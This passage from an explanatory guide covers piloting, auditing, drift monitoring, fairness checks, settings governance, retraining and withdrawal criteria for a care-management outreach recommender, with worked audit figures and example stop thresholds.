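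- She says that she had one glass of wine before the August visit. The worker records "record wrong", which prompts the data team to check the hospital's code. It does not delete the code on her word alone.
- The worker has no training in these questions. They record "outside my role", ask a nurse or counsellor to call her, and carry on helping with her anxiety.

The software's suggestion should not add a substance use problem to Denise's record in any of these cases. If it did, the model's next run would use that guess as a recorded fact and recommend the same support with more confidence.

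The answers would also test Basu and colleagues' explanation that staff often miss the substance use behind a member's anxiety. If workers ask 100 members who get this suggestion and 50 confirm a problem, the explanation is probably right. If only eight do, the tool is mostly prompting workers to ask people with anxiety an awkward question. Some people will not admit to drug use on a first visit, so the plan should repeat the count after workers have known the members for a few months.

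### Piloting with a few teams

The pilot should show whether people can use the tool sensibly. It will be too small to show whether the tool keeps members out of hospital, which would require a trial of the size calculated earlier. In their paper on the outreach recommender, Basu and colleagues plan to monitor visit rates, harmful events and staff satisfaction in pilots. A monitoring plan should also track how long each decision takes and how often workers open the recommendation.

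Choosing two or three pilot teams at random from all those with a stable supervisor gives a fairer picture than using volunteers. Managers usually pilot software with volunteers, who put up with faults and report them but may be unusually keen on the tool or unusually good at their jobs. The teams not chosen can serve as a comparison. The pilot teams should include both new and experienced workers. Six months is a reasonable length for the pilot, because people's reliance on advice can change considerably after the first few weeks.

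Problems may not show up in the acceptance rate. Workers might accept every suggestion within two seconds, or visit notes might describe housing help for a visit logged as diabetes support. A team might also stop suggesting members the software has missed. A supervisor who joins a few visits each month will notice some of these problems sooner than one who relies on a dashboard.

### An audit of 1,000 recommendations

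Suppose five pilot workers each receive ten recommendations a day for 20 working days, for a total of 1,000. They override 150 and accept 850. Reviewers take a random sample of 50 overrides and judge 35 justified. They also check 50 acceptances and find 10 in which the worker should have rejected the recommendation.

In the sample, 70% of the 150 overrides were justified (about 105), and a fifth of the 850 acceptances were wrong (about 170).

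| | Advice was sound | Advice was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker accepted | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Worker overrode | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

The tool gave wrong advice in about 275 cases, and staff caught 105 of them (38%). They rejected only 45 of the 725 sound recommendations (6%), so their overrides showed some judgement. Most of the overrides were justified, but 62% of the wrong advice still got through. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would miss those errors and might conclude that the safeguard worked.

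A low override rate alone does not show whether a team is catching the tool's errors. If a team overrode only 30 of these 1,000 recommendations, it could have caught at most 11% of the 275 wrong ones. With a better tool that was wrong in only 20 cases, the same 30 overrides could have caught every error.

Allowing for chance in both samples, the 38% figure could plausibly be as low as 26% or as high as 52%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the acceptances, because each one sampled represents 17 in the log. Reviewing 200 acceptances instead of 50 would narrow the range to about 32–45%. At ten minutes a case, the larger audit would take about 42 hours, so a plan might do it once a quarter and run a smaller one each month.

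Reviewers' mistakes also affect these estimates. If they wrongly faulted one in ten of the sound acceptances, the true number of wrong acceptances would be about 94 instead of 170, and staff would have caught 53% of the wrong advice. Experts can disagree a lot on this kind of task. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists using the same guidelines had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

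Two reviewers should therefore judge each case separately, using only what the worker could have known at the time. Before seeing what the tool suggested or what the worker did, they should list every next step they would accept. For Denise, the list might include both housing help and diabetes support. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish criteria on which disagreement signals an error from those on which clinicians can reasonably differ, and the order in which to address a member's needs will often be the second kind. The audit should also include a random sample of members who got no recommendation, because reviewing overrides and acceptances won't reveal whom the tool left out.

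A language model could review much faster, but it may miss the errors that matter most here. In one test that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, AI judges did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In care management, the missing fact might be that nobody asked Denise where she keeps her insulin. A judge's results can also depend heavily on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-taking tools, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A plan could use such a judge to find extra cases for people to read, but should not use it to replace the random samples.

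### Drift, and tools that look worse because they work

A recommender can get worse without any change to its code. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes such as changes in patients, clinical practice and data collection. The work requirements due in January 2027 are likely to change who stays enrolled, and a careless analysis could count people who lost coverage as members who had no emergency visits.

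Overall accuracy can hide such changes, as El Arab and colleagues found in several of the studies they reviewed. Each month, a plan should also check for each state how often the tool suggests each action, how many facts are missing and how old the claims are. If housing suggestions halve in March, someone should find out whether members' needs changed or a data feed broke.

A risk model can seem to become less accurate after launch because workers prevent some of the emergency visits it predicts. Suppose that before launch, 40% of the members it flagged went on to have an emergency visit. At that rate, 80 of the next 200 flagged members would have one. If workers help those 200 members and prevent 20 visits, only 60 have one, or 30%. The rate falls even though the model still identifies the same people.

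Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that such figures can lead an organisation to retrain or abandon a good model. They propose adding back the events that the tool prevented:

corrected share = observed share + (events prevented ÷ members flagged)

Here that gives 0.30 + 20 ÷ 200 = 0.40, the same as before launch. The method worked well in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how many events the extra help prevented, which care management programmes seldom have. It also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a recommender like SARSA that repeatedly chooses among nine actions.

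Another option is to hide the tool's output for a random group of members. Ansari and colleagues worry that this may put patients at risk once a tool is part of standard care. The objection is weaker for a recommender that nobody has shown to help, because the members still get a worker. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that organisations need up-to-date data on practice without the model to update it safely. A plan with 20 teams could randomly choose two each year to work without the tool.

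### Gaps between groups

Basu and colleagues propose quarterly fairness checks, yearly retraining, random audits to detect manipulation, and regular reviews of override patterns. The suggestions are sensible, but the researchers have not tested them and give no evidence that a quarter or a year is the right interval.

If the groups are small, a quarterly check will detect only the largest gaps in error rates. Suppose reviewers look at 50 accepted recommendations for Black members and 50 for White members, and about 20% are wrong in each group. The margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. With 200 in each group, it is about 8 points, so a plan may have to combine a year of audits to draw useful conclusions about smaller groups.

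Auditors can make some comparisons without reviewers, because the log already records who got a visit, who got no suggestion and why workers overrode the tool. If "member declined" is recorded twice as often for Spanish speakers, the cause may be a poor translation or a lack of Spanish-speaking staff. These comparisons require members' demographic data. The outreach recommender's research dataset had lost that data, so a plan should check that its own auditors will have it.

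### Inputs and cost settings

Workers can alter a tool's inputs to get the suggestion they want, and this is hard to detect. Some evaluation methods, including the one in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), assume they can't. Software can flag cases where someone edited a fact and the recommendation changed within a few minutes, but it will also flag an honest worker who has just heard about Denise's Friday deadline and entered it. The auditor has to check whether the new entry was true, for example by reading the visit note or asking another worker who knows Denise.

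By adjusting the outreach recommender's settings, managers can change far more recommendations than any worker, and with less effort. Basu and colleagues suggest that teams adjust these settings much as they manage staffing forecasts or visit quotas, but their own results show that this is risky. Raising the penalty on staff effort from 0 to 0.25 cut the expected effort per decision by 93%, from 16.0 to 1.2 units, and the estimated harm rose by about an eighth. Raising the penalty further, to 2.0, lowered effort only to 1.0. A manager who raised the penalty slightly to get through a difficult month could therefore end nearly all home visits.

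The plan should treat each change to a setting like a new version of the software. The person requesting the change first tests it on last month's cases and reports how many members in each group would get a text or call instead of a visit. The head of care management and a clinician must both approve the change, and workers hear about it before it takes effect. It expires after three months unless someone renews it.

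### Retraining on overrides and acceptances

Acceptances are less reliable as training data than they look. In the audit, a fifth of them (170 of 850) were wrong, and a model trained to imitate workers' decisions would learn from these as if they were correct.

It would be just as unwise to choose the model version with the highest acceptance rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues explain that a team that keeps whichever version an AI judge scores highest can end up favouring errors the judge overlooks. The same could happen with busy workers, who may accept "phone call" more readily than "home visit" because it is easier. The software would then learn to suggest phone calls.

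*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* warns that models that adapt too early or too often can follow random noise. Annual retraining is therefore a reasonable default, with an earlier update only if the plan has found a specific fault that new data would fix. If the tool is recommending a food bank that has closed, staff can correct the list of services in an afternoon without retraining the model.

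Before a new version of the tool replaces the old one, reviewers should compare the two versions' suggestions on cases that weren't used to build or choose either version, without knowing which version made each suggestion. The plan should include keeping the old version ready in case the new one does worse in use.

### When to extend, hold or stop

Abou Mrad and colleagues advise setting criteria in advance for withdrawing a system. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a tool will tend to find reasons to keep it. The thresholds here are examples that each plan would need to adjust to its own members and staff.

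| What the plan finds | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Possible serious harm | One case in which following the advice may have delayed urgent care | Switch off that type of advice the same day until a clinician has reviewed the case |
| Workers accepting wrong advice | More than 25% of 200 sampled acceptances | Hold at the current size and fix the cause; stop if the next audit is no better |
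| A gap between groups | Wrong acceptances at least 10 points more common in one group, with 200 or more cases in each | Hold and investigate; switch off the advice responsible |
| Old data | Claims over 90 days old behind more than 10% of suggestions | Hide those suggestions until the data are current |
| An unapproved change to the model or settings | One | Return to the previous version the same day |
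| Too little benefit | A trial rules out the smallest benefit that would justify the cost | Stop |

Small samples would trigger these rules by chance. If the true rate of wrong acceptances is 20%, a sample of 50 cases will still show more than 25% about one time in five. A plan that checked a sample of that size every month would probably have a false alarm within six months, and staff would learn to ignore the rule. With 200 cases, the chance falls to about 3%.

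Passing the audits justifies extending the tool to more teams, but doesn't show that the tool keeps members out of hospital. The plan can test this by adding teams in random order and comparing those that have the tool with those still waiting. If the tool would be hard to withdraw once every team has it, the plan should have the results before the last teams join.

Holding is sensible while someone fixes a known fault, but it can also become a way to avoid a decision. Each hold should have an end date, after which the plan should switch the tool off unless it has evidence for keeping it. Neither the vendor nor a manager whose bonus depends on lower staff costs should make that decision. Any worker should be able to report a dangerous suggestion directly to the person who does.

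The plan also needs to prepare for stopping the recommender, because workers will still need their visit lists, the members' records and a way to reach the nurse. It should practise this during the pilot by switching the recommender off for a day.
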